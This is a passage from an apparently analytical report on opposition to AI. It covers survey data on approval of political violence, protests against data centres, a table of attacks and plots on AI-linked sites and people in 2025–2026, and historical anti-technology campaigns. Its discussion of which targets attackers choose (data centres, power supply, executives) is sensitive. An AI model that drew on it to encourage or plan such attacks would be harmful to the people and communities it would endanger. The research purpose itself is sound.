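Despite these views, few voters saw AI as a top priority in April 2026, the month of the two alleged attacks that Wooldridge cites. In Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, 1% named AI as the country's biggest issue, while 27% named the cost of living. 40% said AI would be more helpful than harmful for humanity, 37% said it would be more harmful, and the rest were unsure.

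The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in a survey ending in March 2026 to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup's figure was already 70% by May, with 48% strongly opposed. Gallup asked about AI data centres and Annenberg about data centres, so the word "AI" may account for some of the gap.

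In a poll covered by Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of opponents of data centres knew of one near their home. The others may fear that one will be built nearby, or they may object to AI in general, as the Virginia experiment suggests.

Who pays for a survey may also affect its results. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) compares surveys from the Pew Research Center and Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres. Pew found that 30% of Americans thought data centres made life worse for nearby residents and 6% thought they made it better. In Airedale's survey, 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. The gap may reflect differences in the questions as well as in the two organisations' interests.

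Some opponents might change their minds for a share of the gains. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who did not support a local data centre how much money it would take to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would not accept less than $1 million. Respondents lose nothing by naming a high price in a survey, so the amounts they would actually accept could be lower. The 22% may also include people who object on principle and would refuse any realistic payment.

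### How many people accept violence

Published estimates of how many Americans accept political violence range from a few percent to more than half, largely because pollsters ask different questions. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) covers 1,115 adult citizens. After the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, YouGov polled 2,643 people (The Independent, *More young adults today believe political violence can be justified*), and the research company CloudResearch polled 1,583 (Fischman, *22% of Americans Under 30 Say Killing Charlie Kirk Was Justified*). Politico and Public First also ran a survey (The Daily Beast, *Younger Americans' Shocking View on Political Violence Revealed in New Poll*). The Harvard Youth Poll (2025) covers young Americans, and Fox News has reported results from the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies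 online extremism.

| Source | What counted as accepting violence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Saying politicians are sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies | 5% |
| Fischman | Calling the murder of Charlie Kirk justified | 12% of everyone, 22% of those under 30 |
| The Independent | Saying political violence is sometimes justified | 20% of those aged 18 to 29 |
| The Daily Beast | Saying there are cases in which political violence is justified | 24% of everyone, over a third of those under 45 |
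| Harvard Youth Poll | Accepting violence in at least one of several circumstances | 39% of young people |
| Fox News, on NCRI | Choosing any answer above zero on a scale of justification from 0 to 6 | 67% on the left, 54% on the right |

Broad questions about violence produce high figures. In the Harvard poll, 28% accepted violence when a government violates individual rights, which might make respondents think of a dictatorship or the American Revolution. Only 10% accepted it in three or more of the circumstances the poll listed. Headlines can broaden the category further. *Global study shows majority of 18-34 year olds support using violence* (Brady, 2025) covers a survey by the communications firm Edelman, but its "majority" includes people who approved only of spreading disinformation or attacking others online.

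Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) also reports that acceptance of violence reflected emotional and economic strain far more than political identity. Of these results, this is the closest to the claim about inequality. In the same poll, 43% of young Americans said they were struggling or getting by with limited financial security. But financial strain means having too little, and the poll can't show whether the success of AI company owners made anyone more willing to accept violence.

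None of these questions is about AI. An earlier NCRI survey came closer by asking about Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI company. According to Fox News, 48% of left-of-centre respondents said killing him would be at least somewhat justified. Musk was also a prominent member of Donald Trump's government at the time, so the answers are poor evidence of hostility to AI. The sample was also not random.

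### Why surveys overstate approval

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer, Matthew Tyler and Clayton Nall argued in 2022 that surveys greatly exaggerate American support for political violence. They ran four experiments in which 4,904 people read about specific acts and then answered a question to check that they had paid attention. The median of earlier estimates was 18.5%, but their own median was 2.9% after they dealt with vague wording and inattentive respondents. Nearly everyone, including people who expressed some support for the violence, wanted the attacker charged with a crime.

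Inattentive respondents inflate estimates of support for violence because true support is low. If 3% of people really approve of an attack and 10% of respondents click at random, half of the random clickers will say yes to a yes-or-no question. That adds five percentage points, so the poll would show about 8% support, more than double the true figure. On NCRI's scale, six of the seven possible answers count as some justification, so the same random clickers would bring the total to about 11%.

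Careless answers can also create false links between grievance and violence. Someone who clicks in the middle of every scale will appear both moderately aggrieved and moderately violent. Westwood and colleagues found that inattention inflated the links between support for violence and its supposed causes about fourfold. This is a reason to doubt the size of the links reported in research on group deprivation, though some studies are less vulnerable. Rottweiler and Gill, for example, excluded people who failed more than two attention checks or finished unusually fast.

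Exaggerated figures on support for violence could cause harm by convincing potential attackers that the public is on their side. People already overestimate their opponents' support for violence. In July 2024, Democrats guessed that 47% of Republicans thought violence against Democrats was justified, but only 13% of Republicans agreed that it was, according to More in Common's *From Our Archives*.

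### The 41% who called a killing acceptable

A gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. Within two weeks, an Emerson College poll of about 1,000 voters found that 17% considered the killer's actions acceptable and 68% unacceptable (Axios, *41% of young voters say UnitedHealthcare CEO killing "acceptable"*, 2024). Among voters aged 18 to 29, 41% considered them acceptable and 40% unacceptable (Political Wire, *More Young Voters Find Killing of Healthcare CEO Acceptable*, 2024).

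The 41% figure, often cited by people who worry about violence against AI executives, is very uncertain. A national poll of 1,000 voters usually includes only 100 to 200 people under 30. With 150 of them, chance alone could move the result by about eight points in either direction. More than half of the 41% chose "somewhat acceptable" rather than "completely acceptable".

Young people in online surveys are also especially likely to give careless or false answers. The Pew Research Center once asked members of online panels that anyone can join whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Emerson recruits some of its respondents from online panels. Random clicking would produce an almost even split between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", like the one Emerson found, but it would take a great many random clickers to account for most of the 41%.

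Some respondents probably used the question to express anger at health insurers. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents wanted the killer to go free, would approve of another killing, or would ever consider violence themselves. Westwood and colleagues' results suggest that many would have said no. But the difference between age groups is probably partly real, since younger people were also more accepting of violence in the CloudResearch, YouGov and Public First polls.

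The Emerson result is better evidence of how the public might react to an AI-related attack than of how many attacks to expect, because very few people who approve of violence commit it. Thompson's killing divided young voters because many Americans already had complaints about insurers and could connect him with those complaints. AI companies also face widespread hostility, particularly from young people, so an attack on one might win some public sympathy.

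## Event records: protests, threats and attacks over AI since 2025

People have held hundreds of protests over AI since the start of 2025, most of them against data centres and nearly all peaceful. Attacks and plots have been few enough to list individually. The people responsible for them usually gave a reason, so it is possible to check how often that reason concerned who gets the gains from AI.

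### Protests and blocked projects

Americans held close to 75 demonstrations against data centres in the first four months of 2026, more than 40% of them in April, according to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). ACLED recorded 789 demonstrations of all kinds in the country that month, so roughly one in 25 was against a data centre. About as many were against Donald Trump, far fewer than in March. His opponents held more than 3,300 protests in a single weekend that month, according to GZERO Media's *Who's protesting in 2026?* (2026).

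On 18 July, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. That is nearly twice as many in one day as ACLED had counted in four months, although the two counts may follow different rules. Humans First organised the protests. Its co-founder Amy Kremer also helped found the Tea Party, a conservative movement concerned with taxes, in 2009. The group objected to an "unaccountable" build-out of data centres and an "unacceptable infringement" on people's liberty, according to CoStar. Kremer said that people had woken up one day to find a "monstrosity" coming to their community. In these statements, she and the group object to people being overruled and do not mention profits.

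Protesters have objected to other uses of AI. In August, ACLED recorded more than twice as many protests as ever before against Flock, a company whose cameras read car number plates.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts local opposition groups and the projects they block or delay. The figures below come from S&P Global, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

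| Period | US projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $100 billion | At least 188 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

There were 396 groups at the end of 2025, so the number more than doubled in three months and then almost stopped growing. The average value of the projects in the table fell from about $5 billion to $1.5 billion. Opponents may have begun to contest smaller projects, or Data Center Watch may have become better at finding them. Its totals also count a delay the same as a rejection.

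Another tracker, Relae, counts only projects that community opposition stopped altogether. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ended four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026) describes a report in which three campaign organisations identified 268 local groups on Facebook and put the number of people involved at more than 360,000. Because joining a Facebook group takes one click, the number who have ever gone to a meeting may be much lower.

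Opponents of data centres have also won votes. In Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000 people, voters removed all four incumbent council members after the council approved a data centre. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists two further restrictions in place or approved by July: New York had the country's first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and residents of Monterey Park in California had voted for a permanent ban.

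Few of the protests have led to arrests. Morales (2026) reports that American police had arrested at least 37 people at protests against data centres by early August 2026, most of whom had behaved peacefully and broken only "petty rules".

In Amsterdam on 6 November, hundreds of protesters entered the building site of a Microsoft data centre, and some clashed with police, who detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing (Corder and Naishadham, 2026, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*; Turki, 2026, *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*). Police said that some protesters had forced their way in, that the site was damaged, and that some belongings included items that might be stolen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*.

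The occupation was part of two days of action in 15 European countries, and most of the other events were small and calm. About a dozen people stood outside a data centre near Berlin, and around 100 gathered in front of the Polish parliament. A month earlier, more than 1,000 people had demonstrated in Milan, with representatives of about 40 local committees. The European campaign wants a moratorium on large new data centres, but Kremer and some of the American organisers do not.

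### A year of online posts

The Soufan Center, which studies security threats, collected social media posts about data centres from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly from X and Reddit. Its staff used software to gather posts that matched a combination of keywords and also searched by hand.

Most of the criticism was about electricity and water. Concerns about electricity included strain on the grid, household bills and who should pay, while those about water covered how much data centres use and whether they pollute it. Complaints about zoning and the forced sale of land were less steady and mostly came after a case had been in the news. Complaints about noise and ugly buildings were even less common, probably because only neighbours experience them. Some posts expressed wider fears about AI, mainly over jobs, the economy, the environment and privacy.

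The number of posts jumped in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards, rising most after particular stories. One was a video in which Georgia residents said the construction of a Meta data centre had contaminated their water. Another was about a Georgia family facing the forced sale of its home for a power line that would send only 20% to 30% of its electricity to residential areas. A third was about a Kentucky farming family that turned down $26 million for part of its land. That family became popular for refusing a share of the AI gains, which is hard to explain if people mainly resent being left out of them.

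Threats made up a small fraction of the posts. The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language over the year but does not give the total number of posts, so the percentage is unknown. Most direct threats targeted buildings and equipment, and a small minority targeted council members, planning officials or companies. Many other posts used violent language about "a data center" or "everyone involved" without naming anyone, and the researchers judged most of these to be rhetoric.

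A threat can frighten the person who receives it whether or not anyone means to carry it out. In May 2026, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, where a disputed data centre was under construction, announced her resignation and cited death threats. Threats against companies were also increasing, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

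The keywords used to search for posts affect which complaints turn up. A search for posts about data centres will turn up complaints about power and water, because data centres use both. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) looked at anti-AI posts more broadly and found that much of that commentary was about AI concentrating wealth in the hands of "a few dozen stakeholders". People also complained that companies and governments did not care what AI did to human life, and that nobody had asked the public. Unequal gains are therefore a common complaint among people who dislike AI, though not a leading one among people who dislike data centres.

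### Attacks and plots

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) provides most of the public information about the attacks up to April 2026. The table also draws on the Soufan Center for the June and July incidents, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) for September, and news reports from Amsterdam for November. It includes incidents where the target was connected with AI or where the people responsible blamed AI, data centres or technology as a whole.

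The last column sorts the stated reasons into six categories: extinction, war and surveillance, ecology, local costs, job loss and concentrated wealth. Objections to data centres' power or water use count as ecology, and objections to its effects on local bills, homes or land count as local costs. The months in brackets give the date of the latest account of each case, and some cases have probably changed since.

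| Date | Place | Target and outcome | Legal status | Stated reason | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Building site of an AI data centre campus | An anarchist cell claimed the attack; no arrest mentioned (May 2026) | The operator's alleged part in mass surveillance and genocide | War and surveillance |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Power supply; 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost electricity | The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed the attack; no arrest mentioned (May 2026) | Protecting the Earth from the fossil fuel industry and AI's demand for power | Ecology |
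| 3 April 2026 | Rome | Alleged plot; the suspect encouraged attacks on major institutions | Police arrested a 26-year-old man (April 2026) | Destroying modern technological society | Ecology, loosely |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Home of a city councillor, who was unhurt | No suspect identified (May 2026) | A note reading "No Data Centers" | Local costs, by inference |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy | Building site of a university technology centre | An anarchist cell claimed the attack; no arrest mentioned (May 2026) | The links between technology, research and war | War and surveillance |
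| 10 April 2026 | California | Home of OpenAI's chief executive; the suspect then allegedly tried to enter the company's headquarters | Police arrested a 20-year-old man the same day (April 2026) | AI as a threat to human existence | Extinction |
| June 2026 | Washington | Alleged plot to kill senior officials at a White House event | The authorities stopped the plot (July 2026) | Many grievances, including data centres' use of water | Ecology |
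| July 2026 | Netherlands | A Microsoft data centre | No arrest mentioned (July 2026) | The undemocratic power of a small group of very wealthy people, and electricity use | Concentrated wealth; ecology |
| September 2026 | Montreal | Offices of Mila, an AI research institute, and of a nearby AI company; broken windows and graffiti | Police questioned one woman and released her without conditions (September 2026) | None beyond a slogan against data centres | None stated |
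| 6 November 2026 | Amsterdam | Building site of a Microsoft data centre; police reported damage | Police detained 150 to 200 people (November 2026) | War, surveillance, electricity use and delayed housing | War and surveillance; ecology; local costs |

The ten incidents differ greatly in seriousness. The attack in Berlin cut off power to tens of thousands of households. The activists at the Dutch data centre in July belonged to Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and the Soufan Center mentions no injuries there. Amsterdam is on the list because of the damage and the clashes with police, but most of those detained there may only have trespassed. None of these accounts mentions a death.

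Several of the categories rest on judgment. The writer of the Indianapolis note said what they opposed but not why. The councillor had supported a data centre in a residential neighbourhood, which makes a local complaint likely, but the writer could equally have feared surveillance or human extinction. The man arrested in Rome allegedly promoted a form of anarchism whose followers want people to return to pre-industrial life, which doesn't fit well into any of the six categories. In Montreal, the only evidence of a motive is the graffiti. Wilkins links the damage to growing fear of an AI doomsday, but someone worried about water could just as easily have written a slogan against data centres.

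A looser rule for inclusion would add other attacks to the list. In spring 2025, anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities. On the same day as the Pisa attack, others damaged power facilities in central France that serve arms factories. People have also sabotaged self-driving taxis in American cities. Lubrano treats the first two as part of the same anti-technology violence, but AI is not among the reported reasons for them. If resentment of wealth commonly motivated attacks on technology companies, it should have been prominent in the Tesla attacks, because Elon Musk, who runs the company, is one of the richest people in the world. But Lubrano writes that the anarchists saw Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental harm presented as green innovation, while peaceful protesters at the time objected to Musk's role in the US government.

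### How often unequal gains appear

Only one of the ten incidents had unequal gains as a stated reason, and it was among the mildest.

| Stated reason | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Ecology | 5 |
| War and surveillance | 3 |
| Local costs | 2 |
| Extinction | 1 |
| Concentrated wealth | 1 |
| Job loss | 0 |
| None stated | 1 |

(The numbers add up to more than ten because people gave several reasons in two of the incidents.)

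The Dutch activists in July came closest to the claim that inequality leads to violence, but their complaint was about the power of a very small, very rich group to make decisions for everyone else without being elected. Political influence is one of the gains from AI, so the incident counts as a dispute over how those gains are distributed. But a tax that gave every Dutch household a share of Microsoft's profits might not have satisfied these activists, because it would leave the company's owners with almost as much influence as before.

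Two further incidents involve unequal gains if the term is read more generously. Geef Tegengas, the group that led the occupation in Amsterdam, opposes capitalism as well as fossil fuels, militarism and large technology projects, according to InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026). The group said it chose this site because the data centre would use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households together and would delay the construction of 30,000 homes. A spokesman, Nathan Timmer, said the data centre's only uses would be "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide. A company gaining while local people wait longer for a home is an example of unequal gains, although Geef Tegengas did not use those words.

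The other possible case is Meudon. Lubrano notes that anarchists who attack technology often describe it as serving the state and its "techno-elites". That complaint is again more about who controls people than who gets the money. Counting both cases would bring the total to three in ten.

Ten incidents are too few to fix the true share. If half of all people who carried out such attacks gave unequal gains as a reason, a random list of ten would contain one such case or none about 1% of the time. If a quarter of them did, it would happen about 24% of the time. So unequal gains are probably not the usual stated reason for attacks over AI, but they could easily be the reason for one in four. (This treats the incidents as independent of one another, which is doubtful, since anarchist groups read each other's statements.)

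The list includes no attack over a lost job, which is more surprising given how many Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs. Perhaps too few people have lost work to AI so far, or too few of them know that AI was the cause. People who lose their jobs may also seldom become violent, or the violent ones may attack targets other than AI companies, and this list would miss those attacks.

Anger about wealth is common in anti-AI posts, but few of the stated reasons for attacks concerned wealth, jobs or living costs, the grievances that sharing AI's gains would address. One explanation is that most of the attackers in Europe already belonged to movements with their own causes. Anarchists who had opposed war and surveillance for years, for example, attacked an AI site for those same reasons. Far more people complain online about billionaires, but most of them don't belong to a group that would help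 them commit violence and don't want to join one.

### Protests for every attack

American protests against data centres far outnumber the attacks. ACLED counted 75 demonstrations up to the end of April, and the 142 protests on 18 July bring the total to 217. The table lists three American incidents from January to July, so there were at least 72 protests for every attack or plot. The true ratio must be higher, because the total leaves out May, June and most of July. Only the Indianapolis attack was mainly about a data centre, and counting it alone gives a ratio of 217 to one.

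For comparison, ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026) looked at more than a million protests and riots over about six years and classed 11.3% of them as riots. If the 75 American demonstrations had turned violent at that rate, eight or nine would have been riots, but ACLED's overview mentions none. The only violence it connects with data centres is the attack on the councillor's home, which was not part of any demonstration. The comparison is rough, since the 11.3% includes mob violence and comes partly from countries with much more of it than the United States, but it suggests that protests against data centres have been unusually calm.

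Nobody has published a count of European protests that would allow the same calculation. The ratio is probably lower there, because six of the ten incidents took place in Europe, where anarchist networks were attacking technology long before ChatGPT. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, or nearly one a year, so its attack in January 2026 was about what one would have expected even without AI data centres. AI may have changed the group's stated reason for attacking more than the number of attacks.

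The wider European figures have no clear trend either. Left-wing and anarchist groups were responsible for 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, according to the Europol figures that Lubrano cites. The total number of attacks also changes, so the number by these groups could have risen while their share fell.

Peaceful and violent opponents sometimes meet. At a conference in Berlin in November 2026, groups that use blockades and sabotage exchanged experiences with groups that work through local councils, according to Turki. Such contact could draw some of the peaceful groups towards sabotage, or it could give the others a reason to try the council first. After the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, the pressure was against violence. The suspect had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and that group and many others distanced themselves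 from the attack and from violence in general.

The low rate of violence describes how opponents of AI usually behave, but it is a poor guide to the worst that one of them might do. The alleged plot in Washington was meant to kill, and a single successful attack on a crowded event would do more harm than all the other incidents in the table combined.

### Missing incidents and uncertain motives

No complete database of attacks on technology exists. Lubrano says researchers have filed many of them under headings such as "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing", and would have to go back through the records to find them. ACLED's *United States* (2023) says its American data leave out events with criminal motives, so whether unexplained damage at a building site counts depends on someone's judgment of the motive. The table above also covers only Europe and North America. Lubrano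 mentions earlier attacks on infrastructure in Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Chile, and analysts writing in English may have missed recent ones.

Missing records make it hard to tell whether violence over AI is increasing. Nine of the ten incidents took place in 2026, but analysts were also paying much more attention by then. In 2022, anarchists in Grenoble cut power to thousands of people in an attack aimed at two companies in the chip industry. Reporters would probably describe the same incident today as an attack on AI, so some of the apparent rise could come from a change in labels. The jump in online posts in April 2026 is also hard to interpret, because news of the two American attacks that month would itself have produced posts.

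News coverage affects the counts of protests and attacks differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *US Protest Events*, a project at Harvard and the University of Connecticut, has a crowd-size estimate for only about 30% of the American protests it records, and larger gatherings are much more likely to have one. A protest by twenty people outside a county office may leave no trace, while an attack on a famous person's home makes the news, so the ratio of protests to attacks can look too low. Minor vandalism also goes unreported, which makes the ratio look too high. Coverage also emphasizes the most dramatic part of a story. Corder and Naishadham's report on the November protests opens with the occupation in Amsterdam and covers the peaceful gatherings in Berlin and Warsaw much further down.

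Statements of responsibility are uncertain evidence of motive because their writers want to persuade people. Someone angry about losing a job may write about saving humanity instead because it sounds less selfish. An anarchist cell may choose whichever cause it expects to win the most sympathy. Statements could also exaggerate the role of inequality, if attackers who care little about it add a line about billionaires because billionaires are unpopular. The claim that unequal gains rarely motivate attacks relies on these statements, so it is uncertain too.

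According to the Soufan Center's account of his online activity before the attack, the suspect in the attack on the OpenAI chief executive's home first took an interest in AI safety, then came to see AI as a threat to human existence, and finally endorsed martyrdom for the cause. This matches the reported contents of his manifesto, so fear of extinction is better supported as a motive here than any other reason in the table. Nothing comparable is public about the people responsible in Meudon, Berlin, Pisa or Montreal, and the police had not identified anyone in Indianapolis by May. Trials may reveal more about the other suspects, including whether they had lost work or money. Until then, the accusations against them are unproven.

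Even a complete list of attacks could not show whether unequal gains cause violence, because the gains were already unequal before any of the attacks. Researchers would need to compare places where people received more of the gains with similar places where they received less. American counties may allow this comparison, because some collect full property tax from a data centre and others waive it to attract the company. If unequal gains lead to threats and violence, local officials should receive fewer threats in the counties that collect the tax. Attacks on officials' homes are too rare to compare this way, but threats and resignations may be common enough.

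## Which targets are likely: data centres, power lines, companies and people

Ten incidents are too few to predict what people angry about AI will attack next, but earlier campaigns against machines, technologies and firms provide more cases. In most of them, attackers chose targets that represented a particular harm. The distribution of money was the main complaint in only two of the seven cases below.

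### What earlier campaigns attacked

The details on the Luddites in this table come from *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006), *Luddites Destroy Woolen Machines* and Klein, a writer for the History Channel. The details on the Earth and Animal Liberation Fronts, which attacked property to protect nature and animals, come from *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) and *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026). The details on Tesla come from Lubrano.

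| Campaign | Scale | Targets | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, from 1811 | More than 200 knitting frames in three weeks of 1811; a mill owner killed in 1812 | Employers' machines and mills | Low pay, shoddy goods and machines that replaced skilled workers | 14,000 soldiers and about two dozen hangings |
| CLODO, France, 1980–83 | Fewer than a dozen known attacks, no deaths | Computer companies and government computers | Computers as tools of control and repression | The group fell silent; police never identified its members |
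| Theodore Kaczynski, United States, 1978–95 | 16 attacks, 3 deaths, 23 people injured | Academics, executives and computer shops, among others | Technology as the destroyer of freedom | His brother recognised his writing; life in prison |
| Earth and Animal Liberation Fronts, United States, 1995–2010 | 239 arsons and bombings, no deaths | New homes, car dealerships, food plants, universities | Protecting animals and land | Steep decline after 2005, during a federal investigation |
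| 5G masts, Britain, 2020 | About 90 masts | Mobile-phone masts | A false belief that 5G caused or spread COVID-19 | Mostly faded within months |
| Tesla, Europe, 2023–25 | A factory's power supply and dealerships in several cities | Company property | Surveillance and environmental harm | Not clearly over; one of the groups struck again in 2026 |
| Health insurance executive, New York, 2024 | One death | The head of UnitedHealthcare | Insurers' profits and conduct, according to writings that police attribute to the suspect | An arrest within days; the suspect pleaded not guilty |

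The Luddites chose their targets more carefully than their reputation suggests. Merchants paid Nottinghamshire's knitters by the piece, and most knitters rented their frames. According to Randall, they objected to falling rates and to the use of wide frames for cheap stockings, which people with little training could make. Wide frames had long produced other goods without dispute. One threatening letter demanded that a merchant pay full price for properly made work. In another, the senders told a Stockport manufacturer that they had held back from burning his factory because other businesses used the building. In March 1811, employers recommended a return to the old rates for good work, and the agreement seems to have held until the autumn.

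Workers sometimes broke machines simply because their employer owned them. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes striking miners near Newcastle who smashed pumping engines in 1789. Deep mining depended on these engines, which had not taken anyone's job, so wrecking them stopped all work and put pressure on the owners.

The Luddites' disputes over unequal gains were with the people who set their pay. A translator who loses clients to AI has no such relationship with the company that built the software. If displaced workers behaved like the Luddites, many would direct their anger at their own employer or client.

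The killing of Brian Thompson, the insurance executive, is the other case in which money was central, though it was a single killing and not part of a campaign. The complaint was about how insurers made their money as well as how much they made. An AI company could attract similar anger if people thought it profited by hurting them.

Kaczynski rejected social justice as a revolutionary goal because, he argued in his manifesto, enforcing it would require the technology he wanted to destroy. No division of AI's profits would therefore satisfy someone who shared his views. CLODO's members said they worked with computers themselves, which suggests that the technology had not left them behind. The people who attacked 5G masts feared a harm that did not exist, and many of the masts did not carry 5G.

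Chermak and colleagues recorded a main motive for each of the 239 arsons and bombings. The most common were protecting animals (45%), opposing urban sprawl (23%) and opposing corporations or business development (20%). The last is closest to a complaint about unequal gains, but it also covers people who simply didn't want something built.

A few people can determine what a whole movement attacks. Of the 59 people convicted of these crimes, seven accounted for 65 of the 147 recorded links between an offender and an offence. Hardly any offenders were known to have attended the movement's protests beforehand. Police made an arrest in only about a third of the incidents, so the offenders in the other incidents may have been different. Still, opinion polls would have been a poor guide to these targets, and the same may be true of targets connected with AI.

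### Fifty years of attacks on American infrastructure

Humpal counted 194 attacks and foiled plots by domestic extremists against American infrastructure from 1970 to mid-2025. The targets included power lines and pipelines, but also businesses connected with a cause, such as laboratories, timber companies and car dealerships.

| Period | Environmental and animal-rights | Far-right, anti-government and accelerationist | Total |
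|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1980s | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| 1990s | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| 2000s | 45 | 1 | 46 |
| 2010s | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 2020 to mid-2025 | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| All years | 142 | 52 | 194 |

The targets changed as the attackers changed. Environmental and animal-rights extremists mostly attacked businesses whose work they opposed, while far-right extremists most often attacked the electricity grid. Some far-right extremists were accelerationists, who hope violence will hasten the collapse of society. Neither group was mainly trying to change how income is shared.

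Humpal describes these targets without counting them, and the table leaves out every other ideology. *Terrorist Attacks Targeting Critical Infrastructure in the United States, 1970-2015* (Miller, 2016) uses the Global Terrorism Database to count attacks by sector, regardless of who carried them out. It lists 454 attacks on commercial premises, 433 on government facilities, 281 on health care (nearly all on abortion clinics and their staff), 222 on financial services and 109 on energy. Only five were on information technology, so past attacks are a poor guide to the risk to data centres.

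Some 70% of the attacks on energy, or about 76, took place in the 1970s, a decade for which Humpal lists three incidents of any kind. The New World Liberation Front, a far-left group in California that claimed to fight for the poor, carried out more than 20 of those roughly 76 attacks. Attacks on the grid are therefore older than Humpal's table suggests, and a few may have been connected to inequality.

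Banks provide the best test of whether people attack companies for getting rich at others' expense. Miller found no terrorist attacks on American financial services from 2003 to 2015, a period that included the financial crisis, the bank bailouts and the Occupy Wall Street protests against the richest 1%. The database Miller used omits vandalism and plots that nobody tried to carry out. But banks were at least as unpopular then as AI companies are now, and the anger led to protests and votes rather than a wave of terrorism. Some of the 222 earlier attacks were robberies to raise money for a cause.

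The often-cited figure of 163 physical attacks on the grid in 2022 comes from the Department of Homeland Security. It includes ordinary vandalism, so it is not comparable with Humpal's count of 38 incidents in five and a half years.

### Data centres

Most of AI is out of sight and therefore hard to attack, but data centres give it "a physical address", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. People with unrelated complaints can oppose the same building. Neighbours may object to the noise, climate activists to the electricity use, pacifists to the military customers, and people who fear human extinction to the computing itself. Those who have attacked or damaged three European data centres or building sites since November 2025 gave reasons ranging from surveillance to concentrated wealth.

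Data centres also make unequal gains unusually easy to see, because local residents live with the power lines and construction traffic while most of the profits go elsewhere. There will also be more data centres to object to. The Counter Extremism Project cites official estimates that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

The same overlap of complaints also strengthens peaceful opposition. But data centres are probably the most likely AI-related target for property damage, especially in Europe.

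### Electricity supply

Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, distinguishes attacks on people, which are meant to inspire others, from attacks on infrastructure, which are meant to weaken the technological system. Someone who wants a larger share of what industrial society produces has little reason to cut off a city's power, unlike someone who wants that society to end.

Most of the recent cases fit this distinction. In 2024, the anarchist Vulkangruppe cut power to Tesla's factory near Berlin, stopping production for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. In 2025, anarchists cut power to a Berlin technology park and tens of thousands of households. Saboteurs caused a blackout during that year's Cannes Film Festival and said that local technology factories were among their targets. These groups would probably continue such attacks whether or not AI made anyone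 poorer.

### Company premises

Offices, factories and shops carry a company's name, so damaging them sends a message even if the company hardly notices the cost. Attackers have targeted them over many grievances, from surveillance (CLODO) to animal testing. The clearest AI-related example so far is the broken windows in Montreal.

People angry about their pay are more likely to attack their employer's premises than an AI company's. In April 2026, a warehouse worker in California allegedly set fire to the distribution centre where he worked, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. Prosecutors say he complained about low pay and compared his act to Thompson's killing. AI was not among his reported complaints, so the case should not be counted as an attack over AI. However, it resembles what the Luddites did more closely than any of the attacks over AI do, and a worker replaced by software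 might choose a similar target.

### Executives and researchers

Chief executives can become targets because they publicly represent their companies and because of what they say. William Horsfall, a mill owner whom Luddites killed, had said he wanted to ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood, according to Klein. AI executives are rich, famous and often quoted on the jobs their products will eliminate, so people who object to unequal gains could easily blame them.

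The one serious case so far is the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly motivated by fear of extinction. Lubrano reports that the suspect had talked months earlier of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with killing Thompson. If the allegations are true, the suspect got the idea of targeting an executive from a case with a quite different grievance. Such imitation makes attacks on executives hard to predict from people's complaints about AI. These attacks remain rare. Lubrano's other examples of anti-technology attacks on company heads are one in Italy in 2012 and one in Chile in 2017.

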